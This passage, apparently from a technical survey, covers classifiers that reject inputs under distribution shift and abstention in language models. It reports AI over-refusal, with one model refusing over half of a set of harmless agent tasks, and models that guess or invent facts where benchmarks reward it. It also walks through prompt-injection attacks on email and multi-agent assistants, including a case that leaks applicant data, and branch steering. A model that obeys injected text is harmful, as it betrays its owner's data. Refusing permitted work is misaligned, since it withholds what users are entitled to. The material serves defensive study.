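Suppose the correct label is 1 for numbers inside some unknown interval and 0 for all others. If the training data includes numbers labeled 1, the learner can answer 1 for anything between the smallest and largest of them. On each side, it can answer 0 from the nearest number labeled 0 outwards. Only the two gaps between these regions are uncertain, so a learner that rejects inputs in the gaps makes no errors.

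A training set of 1,000 numbers that are all labelled 0 is harder. The interval must lie inside one of the 1,001 gaps around these numbers, but the learner can't tell which. If it answers 0 everywhere, an attacker who knows the interval can make every answer wrong. If it rejects every gap, it makes no errors but also rejects almost all legitimate inputs, because new numbers rarely match those in the training set.

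The learner can solve this if it sees 1,000 unlabelled test inputs. It rejects any gap that holds more than 50 of them and answers 0 everywhere else. It makes at most 50 errors on the test inputs, because the whole interval lies in a single gap, which is either rejected or holds at most 50 of them. It rejects at most 19 gaps, because 20 such gaps would hold at least 1,020 test inputs.

The same idea works against Goodfellow's attacker, who finds one input that causes an error and sends it repeatedly. A fixed rule that looks at each input separately will accept every copy if it accepts the first, but a rule chosen after seeing the test inputs can respond to the repetition. Many similar inputs can also arrive without an attacker. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a model trained on lung scans from before 2019 that later receives scans of COVID-19 patients, which may each look normal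 but are suspicious as a group.

### Rejectron

Their algorithm, Rejectron, looks for other classifiers that fit the training data equally well but would answer the test inputs differently:

1. Train h on the labelled examples. It makes no errors on them, since at least one rule in C, namely f, fits them all.
2. Search C for a classifier c that agrees with h on every training example and disagrees with it on as many of the still-accepted test inputs as possible.
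3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, reject every input, present or future, on which c and h disagree. Then return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop.

The learner can carry out step 2 with ordinary error minimization. It builds a dataset that contains each training example n + 1 times with the label h gives it, and each accepted test input once with the opposite of h's label. It then picks the classifier in C with the fewest errors on this dataset. Disagreeing with h on a single training example adds more errors than a classifier could avoid on all the test inputs together, so the chosen classifier always agrees with h on the training data. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

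This limits errors even without test labels because the true rule f agrees with h on all the training data, which makes f one of the candidates in step 2. If the system accepted inputs that h misclassified, and these made up more than a share ε of the test inputs, f would disagree with h on exactly those inputs and the algorithm could not have stopped.

The argument about false rejections is more familiar. Rejectron never rejects a training example, because every c agrees with h on all of them. If a rejection rule is built from a small number of classifiers and rejects none of the n training examples, then with high probability it will reject only a small fraction of new examples from P.

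### How much data the guarantee needs

The bound depends on the VC dimension d of the class, the largest number of inputs that rules in C can label in every possible way. For intervals d is 2. An interval can include or exclude any two numbers in all four combinations, but it can't include the outer two of three numbers without the middle one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, err_Q is at most 2ε\* and rej_P is at most ε\*, where

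ε\* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

The table works this out for d = 10 and δ = 0.05.

| Labelled examples (and as many unlabelled) | ε\* | Bound on err_Q | Bound on rej_P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.286 | 57% | 29% |
| 100,000 | 0.099 | 20% | 9.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.034 | 6.8% | 3.4% |

With 10,000 examples, the error bound is worse than guessing. Reducing it to 1% takes about 60 million examples. The learner can also trade errors for rejections, or the reverse, because for a given number of examples the bound on rejections is inversely proportional to the permitted error.

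A better algorithm could improve the constants but not the rate. For every d there is a class of rules and a pair of distributions for which no learner can bring the expected value of err_Q + rej_P below a constant times √(d/n), however many unlabelled test inputs it has. When there is no distribution shift and some rule in the class fits perfectly, the error shrinks roughly as d/n, so ten times the data cuts it about tenfold, compared with about threefold under arbitrary shift.

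In the result above, Q cannot depend on the trained classifier, which rules out an adaptive attacker. A companion theorem removes this restriction. The learner trains h, and then an attacker who knows h, P, the training data and the algorithm takes n genuine test inputs and replaces as many as they like with anything. Rejectron then selects which inputs in the altered test set to reject. With probability at least 1 − δ, at most a share ε\* of that set is accepted and misclassified, and at most a share ε\* consists of unaltered inputs that are rejected. Here ε\* is √(2d log₂(2n)/n) + log₂(1/δ)/n, or about 5.9% for 100,000 inputs with the same d and δ. The guarantee holds even though the attacker can work out in advance which inputs Rejectron will reject.

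The guarantee does not protect any particular input, though. 5.9% of 100,000 is 5,900 wrong answers, and one of them could be the bad loan approval a fraudster needs. The guarantee is much more useful against a spammer, who profits from volume.

The bounds also stay the same under poisoning if the attacker labels the added training examples correctly, because f still fits all the data, provided Rejectron gives the training data enough weight. The proof fails if the labels are wrong, because the learner may then discard f.

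### Experiments on letters and digits

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version on handwriting. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lowercase letters and built two test sets of 48,000 images, each half ordinary lowercase letters. In the "natural" set, the other half were capitals. In the "adversarial" set, the other half came from a simulated spammer who found one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies, changing a single pixel in each by at most 4 brightness levels out of 256.

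For comparison, they ran SelectiveNet, a network from 2019 that learns to reject inputs but sees only training data.

| SelectiveNet tested on | Rejected | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary lowercase letters | 21.08% | 0.02% |
| Natural set, half capitals | 45.89% | 0.81% |
| Adversarial set, half copied errors | 24.04% | 76.78% |

SelectiveNet handled the capitals very well, mostly by rejecting them, and failed on the copies. (The 76.78% presumably refers to the copied half alone. The network almost never erred on ordinary letters and accepted most of them, so errors could not make up that much of its answers on the whole set.)

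The simplified method trains one model to tell training inputs from test inputs and rejects those that clearly belong to the test set. At a suitable threshold, it rejected few ordinary letters and made few errors on either test set. This held for both a random forest that misclassified 3.6% of ordinary letters and a neural network that misclassified 1.3%. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) adds a test on classifying digits as odd or even, with digits 0 to 5 in training and all ten at test time. The method again gave a better trade-off between errors and false rejections than SelectiveNet.

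These results are encouraging but limited. The copies were almost identical, which made them easy to detect as a group, and a spammer could vary them more. A defender can measure false rejections on held-out data but has no test labels to measure errors with, so finding a suitable threshold is harder in practice than picking one from a graph of the results. The theorem also does not cover the one-model shortcut.

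*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) shows with four points how the shortcut can fail. Let C be the rules that split a plane with a straight line through the origin. The training data consists of a point u and its mirror image −u, and the test data adds another point v and its mirror image −v. The labels of u and −u don't determine those of v and −v, so the system should reject v and −v. But any line through the origin puts v and −v on opposite sides, so it can't separate both from the training points.

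### The cost of computing the answer

Rejectron needs close to the minimum possible number of examples, but its search step can take far too long. The artificial dataset in step 2 is usually inconsistent, so no classifier fits it perfectly and the learner has to find the one that fits best. This problem is NP-hard for some very simple classes of classifiers, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

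Kalai and Kanade's algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, requires less of the learner, which only has to avoid one kind of mistake. They prove that no weaker learner would be enough. The algorithm first separates the inputs that h labels 0 from those it labels 1. Within each group, it trains classifiers to pick out test inputs while almost never picking out a training input. In the four-point example, each group contains one old point and one new one, which a line through the origin can separate.

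Even that can be hard to achieve efficiently. Conjunctions, which are rules such as "fever and cough and no rash", are easy to learn without distribution shift. But an efficient PQ learner for them would also give an efficient way to learn DNF formulas, which join several conjunctions with "or". Whether DNF formulas can be learned efficiently was still an open problem in May 2026.

One way around the difficulty is to let the learner reject the entire test set rather than individual inputs, as in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023). If the learner accepts, its classifier must have an error of at most ε on the test distribution. If the training and test inputs have the same distribution, the learner must accept with high probability.

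Their main method computes the average of every product of up to k input features on the test data, and rejects the test set if any average differs noticeably from its value under the training distribution. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels and uses its sign as the classifier. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so if the averages match, a polynomial that is close to the right answer on the training data is also close on the test data. The method doesn't have to establish that the two distributions are the same, which can take a number of examples exponential in the number of features.

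With 100 features, the number of averages still grows from about 177,000 for k = 3 to 1.7 billion for k = 6. For decision trees, k grows only with the logarithm of the tree's size. But the method assumes that the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian, and even then it cannot handle some classes. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to neural networks. Its fastest algorithm covers networks with a single hidden layer and a particular smooth activation function, and also requires conditions on the training distribution.

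Rejecting the whole test set lets an attacker who contributes some strange inputs get everyone else's inputs rejected too. Papernot's gate for training batches has the same weakness.

### Iterative Chow Filtering

*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) returned to rejecting individual inputs and gave the first efficient PQ learners for several function classes, again assuming a fixed training distribution. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) made PQ learning much faster. Chow filtering is named after Chow parameters, which are averages of products of features weighted by a classifier's output. C. K. Chow, who also worked out the cost rule for rejection, introduced them in 1961.

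Requiring these averages to match would be too strict. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the test inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the classifier outputs 1 for positive numbers. It outputs 1 on half of the training inputs and all of the test inputs, so the averages differ. But the system should accept the test inputs, since they all fall within the training range. The new method therefore requires only that no average be much more than R times as large on the accepted test inputs as on the training inputs.

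To enforce this, the algorithm looks for a polynomial that is small on average over the training inputs with a given predicted label but large over the accepted test inputs with that label. It then finds a cut-off that the polynomial exceeds at least R times as often on test inputs as on training inputs, rejects every input above it, and repeats until no such polynomial remains. Each round removes at least R times as much of Q as of P. Together, the rounds can't remove more than all of Q, so they remove at most about 1/R of P.

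However, errors can grow by a factor of R, because Q may concentrate on inputs the classifier mislabels. With R = 20, the system rejects at most about 5% of legitimate inputs, but a training error of 0.2% can become an err_Q of about 4%, even if one rule in the class labels everything correctly.

The analysis requires two polynomials, one always below the true rule and one always above it, with a small average gap between them on the training distribution. The 2024 algorithms required the average squared gap to be small, which for many classes is known to be possible only with polynomials of far higher degree. For DNF formulas made of s conjunctions over d yes-or-no features, with every combination of feature values equally likely in training, the running time fell from about d to the power √s to about d to the power log² s. This nearly matches the best known running time for learning without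 any shift. Chandrasekaran and colleagues leave open whether efficient PQ learning requires such polynomials.

### Asking for labels

Some assumption about the training distribution is unavoidable. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the training distribution can be anything, rejecting whole test sets is no easier than rejecting single inputs.

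The proof turns the crude learner into a fine one. If a learner rejects a set of m test inputs but would accept m training inputs, then swapping the inputs one at a time must change its decision at some point. That swap gives a test that distinguishes individual test inputs from training inputs slightly better than chance, by an amount proportional to 1/m. The algorithm combines many such tests to divide the input space into regions. It rejects inputs in regions where nearly all inputs come from Q, and uses the crude learner's classifier in regions where that learner accepts. In regions where nearly all inputs come from P, it can give any answer because test inputs seldom fall there.

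The crude version is therefore also hard for halfspaces, which divide inputs with a flat boundary, unless the training distribution is restricted.

Klivans and colleagues also avoid this difficulty by letting the learner choose inputs and ask for their correct labels. With such queries, the learner can locate the boundary of a halfspace very precisely and answer only inputs that lie clearly to one side. It then transforms the remaining training inputs so that a fair share lie far from the boundary in the new coordinates, and repeats until it has covered nearly all of the training distribution. The procedure is efficient for any P and any Q.

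The queries also remove the need for unlabelled test inputs. The learner makes all its queries before it receives any test data, then judges each input separately. It accepts an input only if its estimate of the boundary determines the label, so there is no error for a spammer to repeat. However, the result covers only halfspaces, and someone must be able to label every input the learner queries. That may be easy when a simulation or a costly laboratory test supplies the label, and harder when the query is an artificial image that doesn't look like anything.

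### Stopping partway through a task

An agent that acts in many steps must decide at each step whether to continue. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) adapts Rejectron to imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. The program has recordings of the expert's actions in a familiar environment. From the new environment, it has only the situations the expert passed through, but not the expert's actions.

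The SeqRejectron algorithm trains one policy to act and selects a few others, called validators, that fit the same recordings. The policy stops as soon as any validator disagrees with it. When policies always choose the same action in the same situation, the amount of data needed does not grow with the number of steps, provided the total loss from mistakes in a run is bounded and the set of possible policies stays the same size.

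Goel and colleagues tested a practical approximation with 30 recorded demonstrations per task. When the program stopped, the expert took over. For the changed environment, the table shows how far these handovers closed the gap between a program that never stops and the expert.

| Task | Change | Gap recovered | Runs stopped in the familiar environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
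| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| Two-legged walker | Motors at 40% of normal torque | 51% | 1.6% |

Choosing the validators carefully made a clear difference only for the pendulum. In the other four tasks, validators picked at random from the same pool of policies did about as well. When the researchers instead gave the walker a single shove at the start, the method recovered nothing, because the situations that followed looked familiar. The theory also sets no limit on how often the program stops in the new environment, and a large shift can make it stop in nearly every run.

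### What a deployed network does not satisfy

The proofs assume that the true rule belongs to a known class with a modest VC dimension. Nobody can write down such a class for "photographs that contain a pedestrian". Developers use large neural networks partly for that reason, and the VC dimension of a network with millions of parameters can run into the millions. For d = 1,000,000, Rejectron's formula requires about 19.5 billion labelled examples, and as many unlabelled ones, to bring ε\* down to 0.1. Networks often do much better than such formulas predict, but the formula can't then justify trusting them.

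If no rule in the class is perfect, the guarantee weakens quickly. Suppose the best rule has an error rate of up to η on both P and Q. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no learner can then guarantee that the error rate on Q and the rejection rate on P are both below √(η/8). For η = 1%, this bound is about 3.5%, more than three times η.

The labelling rule f must also stay the same. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of illegal images, which US law defines by their content alone, and note that a change in the law would change f. Rejectron cannot detect such a change, known as concept shift, because it receives no test labels.

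Except for the halfspace method with label queries, these algorithms need a large collection of test inputs before they decide what to reject. A platform that screens uploaded images can run the check every night and remove what it missed during the day, but a car approaching a junction has one image and must act on it immediately. The car could apply a rejection rule computed from yesterday's images, but the guarantee would cover today's images only if they came from the same distribution, and an attacker can change what they send from one day to the next.

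## Abstention and refusal in language models

The methods described so far compare a model's inputs with a training distribution that the defender can sample. Large language models train on much of the public web and accept any text, so nobody can say which inputs are out of distribution for them. A prompt's apparent familiarity is also a poor guide to whether the model can answer it. A model can often translate a sentence that nobody has written before, but a question about an obscure person's birthday may have no answer in the training data, even though it resembles thousands of other questions.

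A classifier for cats and dogs has no output for a bus. A language model can output "I don't know", but getting it to do so at the right times is difficult. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at a dose of 5 milligrams per kilogram, without mentioning the dog's weight. The wording is ordinary, so a test for unusual inputs would probably accept the question, but the model should ask for the weight.

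A language model may have to decline because it does not know the answer, because its developer disallows the request, or because the instruction comes from someone with no authority to give it. A check for one of these problems does little to detect the others, because the first depends on what the model has learned, the second on what the user wants, and the third on who wrote the text.

### Why guessing pays

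Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why models give confident false answers, known as hallucinations, instead of admitting ignorance. Part of the explanation lies in pretraining, when the model learns to imitate a large body of text. Even if that text contains no errors, they prove that

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model produces an error. V is the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones. The term err_iiv is the share of statements misclassified when the model's probabilities are used to separate valid statements from errors, in a mix of half valid statements and half random errors. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration and is usually small after pretraining.

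A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. Suppose a model misclassified 30% of birthday statements. Then at least 59%, minus δ, of the birthday statements it produced would be false. A model that always output "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would imitate the training text so badly that δ would be close to 1. A related bound applies to facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

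Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but the benchmarks that developers compete on discourage this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for that answer, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. The tenth gives partial credit, though perhaps less than for a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

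Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. With one point for each correct answer, it scores about 70 if it guesses and 60 if it abstains. If each wrong answer also subtracts a point, guessing scores about 60 + 10 − 30 = 40, and abstaining still scores 60.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target t to the instructions of existing benchmarks. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). A model that is right with probability p should then answer only if

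p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) > 0

which simplifies to p > t. This is Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 1 − t. Stating the target matters because a model cannot choose the best threshold for a penalty it doesn't know about. It also lets testers check whether the model becomes more cautious as t rises.

### Unanswerable questions

AbstentionBench tests whether models decline to answer when they should. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. A question may have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, concern events after the model's training, leave out necessary facts or be unclear about what the user wants. For several mathematics and science datasets, Kirichenko and colleagues took ordinary test problems and deleted everything before the final question. The datasets also contain answerable questions, so a model can't do well by declining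 everything.

AbstentionBench tested 20 models and used another language model to judge whether each response abstained. The judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. Abstention scores ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a medical set with missing information. Larger models were hardly better than small ones, and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion.

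Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. Their comparison paired two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models on which each was based. The reasoning models correctly abstained 24% less often on average, even in mathematics, where reasoning training had improved their accuracy. They often invented facts missing from the question and solved the resulting problem. Letting one of them reason for longer raised its accuracy but left its abstention the same or worse.

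The reasoning often contained doubt before the model gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also finds that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but fail to abstain. Reasoning training usually rewards a correct final answer, so it may teach models to answer despite this doubt. A prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models, which suggests that they already had some ability to abstain but were not using it.

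The models in AbstentionBench date from 2025 or earlier, but newer models still face a tradeoff between abstention and recall. Anthropic reports in its September 2026 system card that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory. Mythos 5.1 gives more correct answers but also more incorrect ones. Its net score is slightly lower, though it would rank higher on a benchmark that counted only correct answers.

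*Behold Mythos!* describes a similar split in results on AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5 ranked first for factual recall but 15th on the measure of how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining. It still came first on the combined index, so the separate scores are more useful to someone who can't tolerate wrong answers.

### Stopping partway through an answer

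Reasoning models can spend thousands of tokens on an answer that turns out to be wrong. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, let the system abstain at any point while the model is writing. Let V be the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the question and the text so far. A correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0, and abstaining r. The system stops as soon as

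V < r

This is again Chow's rule, with a rejection cost of 1 − r, but the system applies it at every token rather than once.

Davidov and colleagues prove that if V is known exactly, the rule never does worse on average than always finishing. It can do worse than waiting until a fixed point in the text, because a line of reasoning that looks hopeless early may recover. In practice the system has to estimate V, so they trained a small network to predict success from the language model's internal state, which adds very little computation.

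They tested two small language models on competition mathematics and set the system to abstain on 90% of problems.

| Model | Accuracy when it answers everything | Best older method at 90% abstention | Stopping during reasoning at 90% abstention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3 | 16% | 34% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 | 43% | 75% | 91% |

Phi-3 would normally get 16 out of 100 problems right and 84 wrong. With the stopping rule, it answers 10 and gets about 6 right. The system loses about ten correct answers and avoids about 80 wrong ones. This is worthwhile only if wrong answers do real harm or a better solver can take over.

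A system can also require evidence for each part of an answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes a system that splits a scientific claim into conditions and uses a separate model to compare each condition with sentences from the literature. The system supports the claim only if it finds support for every critical condition, and it treats missing evidence as missing rather than as weak support. Withholding low-confidence results substantially reduced errors in tests with six language models.

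This is close to a fail-safe default, but the version for yes-or-no questions is less strict. It can answer "yes" when evidence supports one critical condition and no evidence contradicts the others. The confidence score doesn't correct for this, because it uses only the condition with the clearest evidence.

### Requests that a developer disallows

A model may be able to answer requests that its developer wants it to refuse, such as requests for help attacking a computer network. Low confidence is not a useful warning for such requests, because a correct answer may do the most harm.

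Developers train models to refuse by showing them examples of disallowed requests paired with refusals. The examples cover only some of the ways people write, and the model has to generalise to the rest, so refusal training is subject to distribution shift like any other training. It may also leave the model's ability to fulfil those requests in place, much as chat training suppressed ChatGPT's memorised text without removing it.

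Many developers add separate classifiers that check requests before the model answers and check answers before the user sees them. This resembles Papernot's admission control. Checking answers is useful because a harmless-looking question can produce a harmful answer. Refusal training and the classifiers probably miss many of the same requests, because developers are likely to build both from similar examples. If each missed 1% of harmful requests, the share that got past both would therefore probably be higher than the 0.01% expected if their errors were independent.

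Both measures allow an answer by default and block it when they detect something forbidden, which Saltzer and Schroeder would call exclusion. For some subjects, developers have moved closer to permission. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations working in these fields can apply for access to Mythos. Legitimate researchers whom the safeguards block can therefore get permission by proving who they are. But the safeguards still have to recognise requests on restricted subjects, so Fable answers any they miss.

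Refusing harmless requests can make a model much less useful. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, gave Claude Fable 5 a set of 97 harmless office, banking and travel tasks, and it refused 52 of them, or 53.6%. The tasks come from AgentDojo, a benchmark built to test attacks on AI agents, and the researchers suspect that the model associated the setting with attacks. If so, it would refuse ordinary work much less often. (They also report that Fable 5 completed 69% of the tasks in its basic configuration, so either some refusals did not end the task or the count comes from another configuration.)

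### Text from sources with no authority

An assistant that manages someone's email reads instructions from its owner and messages from anyone who knows the address. The software around the model can tell the two apart, but it joins them into one stream of tokens before the model reads them. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) attributes prompt injection to this step. If an email tells the assistant to forward its owner's messages to a stranger, the model may obey because it cannot reliably tell the sender's text from the owner's.

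A system vulnerable to prompt injection has discarded its record of who wrote each piece of text. Prompt injection is therefore a failure of data provenance at inference time, as poisoning is during training.

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in emails, or train a detector to find them, but both methods infer from an instruction's wording whether it is authorized. Willison considers even a detector that catches 99% of prompt injections inadequate against attackers. In 2023 he proposed using two language models instead. A privileged model receives the owner's request and selects which tools to use, but never receives outside text. A quarantined model processes the outside text but cannot use tools.

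This prevents an email from adding an action, but not from changing the details of one the owner requested. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes may get the quarantined model to return their own address instead of Bob's. The assistant then sends the document to the attacker.

### Labelling every value with its source

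CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, adds source tracking to the two-model design. Its name is short for "capabilities for machine learning". A capability here is a label attached to a value, recording where the value came from and who may read it. Willison gives the example of an owner who asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder:

1. The privileged model reads only the request and writes a short program that fetches the email, asks the quarantined model for the address, and sends the reminder there.
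2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software rather than a language model, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the recipient against a security policy. If the address is on the owner's list of trusted contacts, it sends the reminder. If not, it can ask the owner to approve it.

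An instruction in the email to forward other messages has no effect because the program contains no such step. If the email contains a false address, the policy can stop the message. This check works even when the email misleads the quarantined model, because the label depends on where the address came from, not on the email's wording.

In *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), each policy is a small program that receives the requested action, its inputs and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny". Because the interpreter handles every tool call, it can provide the complete mediation that Saltzer and Schroeder wanted.

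The system must keep labels on data when it combines them. A common rule is that a result is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy input. For secrecy, only people who may read all the inputs may read the result. If Alice and Bob may read one document and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may read a summary of both.

### What the protection costs

CaMeL stops attacks very well, but reports of its usefulness differ widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says it stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a much larger loss of usefulness with an adapted version of the released code. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while SecureClaw, a rival defence, completed 59.

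The choice of language model and the set-up probably explain some of this difference. CaMeL's privileged model writes its program before it receives any tool results, so it needs each tool's return format in advance. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions omit these formats. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add them to get reasonable performance, as CaMeL's designers had done in the original tests.

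Even with these descriptions, CaMeL made agents less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on AssetOpsBench, where a coordinating agent delegates industrial maintenance work to four specialists. Running CaMeL on every agent reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points, averaged across five language models. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, so better planners may reduce it.

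### Losing the labels between agents

A label protects data only as long as every part of the system preserves the label. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, another sent notifications, and a coordinator gave them instructions. The owner asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague named Julie.

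The researchers put an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator treated the text as untrusted and did not act on it. But the coordinator included its summary in a written instruction to the notification agent, which treated everything from the coordinator as its user's request. The notification agent sent the summary to both Julie and the outside address.

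Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that such a failure can occur in any hierarchy of two or more agents that includes an untrusted data source, if the agents are flexible enough to pass on what they read. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planner never sees the data. The table gives the share of 949 attacks that succeeded against a multi-agent version of AgentDojo.

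| Language model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past individual CaMeL used this weakness. GPT-5.5's 0.0% attack success rate without CaMeL was measured with fixed attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues note that in a large test with adaptive attackers, some attacks succeeded against every leading model. The case for multi-CaMeL rests more on its design, which prevents untrusted text from adding actions however an attacker words it. On AssetOpsBench, the separate data channel lowered scores by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than 1 point for the two strongest models.

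### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Some requests need a planner that can react to untrusted text. If an owner asks an agent to complete today's tasks in a to-do app, for example, the planner can't select the right tools until the list is read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that plans one step at a time. FIDES keeps untrusted results in hidden variables, and its planner can query a quarantined model for limited facts about them, such as a choice from a fixed set of options.

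FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo when its policies were on. It also completed more tasks than a basic planner, by 8% with GPT-4o and 16% with the reasoning model o1. A basic planner that reads an untrusted email taints everything it does next, so the policies block its later actions. FIDES hides the email from the planner, which keeps the planner's context trusted. With the policies off, practical attacks succeeded against FIDES too, so the security comes from the policies.

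Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect. A policy can check the recipient of an email, but a click at a given screen position may log in, delete a file or open an advertisement. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote a complete program with branches for whatever might appear. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. The protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

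An attacker could not add steps to these programs but could still influence which branch the agent took, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one test, an advertisement that imitated a cookie notice led the agent to an attacker's website, because the program already contained a step for closing cookie notices. Comparing the screen with the page's underlying code, or using a second vision model, can catch some cases, but these checks are also estimates.

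CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, moves some of CaMeL's checks to before the program starts. Suppose a security team requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval step only when the program reached the disconnection, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT checks every path through the program first and returns any path that breaks a rule to the planner to fix. Because it assumes that a loop may run any number of times, it can reject a safe program.

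All these systems need someone to write and update the policies. Willison worries about leaving this to ordinary users, since he finds such rules difficult himself after two decades in application security. A policy that asks the owner about every unfamiliar recipient avoids some of that work, but people who see too many approval requests start to approve them without reading.

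## What happens after a rejection, and what refusing costs

When a model gives no answer, the system still needs a fallback, which is another way to handle the input. The system can pass the input to a person, a simpler rule, or another tool. It can also bring a machine to a safe stop or turn the user away.

Fallbacks make mistakes too, and these count towards the error rate of the whole system. If the model answers a share φ of inputs with selective risk R, and the fallback gets a share F of the rejected ones wrong, the overall error rate is

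φR + (1 − φ)F

In the earlier example of 1,000 inputs, the model errs on 2% of the 800 it classifies with high confidence and 30% of the 200 it classifies with low confidence. Answering everything gives an error rate of 7.6%. Sending the low-confidence inputs to human reviewers who get only 5% of them wrong lowers the overall rate to 2.6%. Sending them to a crude rule that gets 35% of them wrong raises it from 7.6% to 8.6%. Designers should therefore measure a fallback's accuracy on rejected inputs, which may be hard for people as well, rather than on typical ones.

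The formula ignores the harm that refusal itself does. Saltzer and Schroeder could treat refusal as safe because they were protecting files, and a file that nobody opens stays as it was. Blocking an unknown program is similar. Its owner has to wait, which is annoying and sometimes expensive, but the program can't do damage in the meantime. A car in traffic is different because stopping affects everyone behind it, and finding a safe place to stop depends on the same surroundings that the car has failed to interpret. For a network alarm, it isn't obvious what "no answer" should mean, since silence may let an attack through and an alert takes up an analyst's time.

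Designers can also make the response depend on how reliable the verdict seems. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a website that looks for fake accounts. If the system accepts the classifier's verdict that an account is fake, the owner has to send proof of identity. If it rejects the verdict as unreliable, the owner only has to solve a CAPTCHA (a small puzzle meant to stop automated programs) at the next login, so a wrongly suspected customer loses only a few seconds.

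### Quarantining malware that looks new

Malware detection is a good setting for measuring the downsides of rejection because malware writers keep changing their code. *Trident* (2026) notes that they often submit early versions to public detection tools, presumably to learn what gets caught. Researchers in this field call any resulting distribution shift "concept drift".

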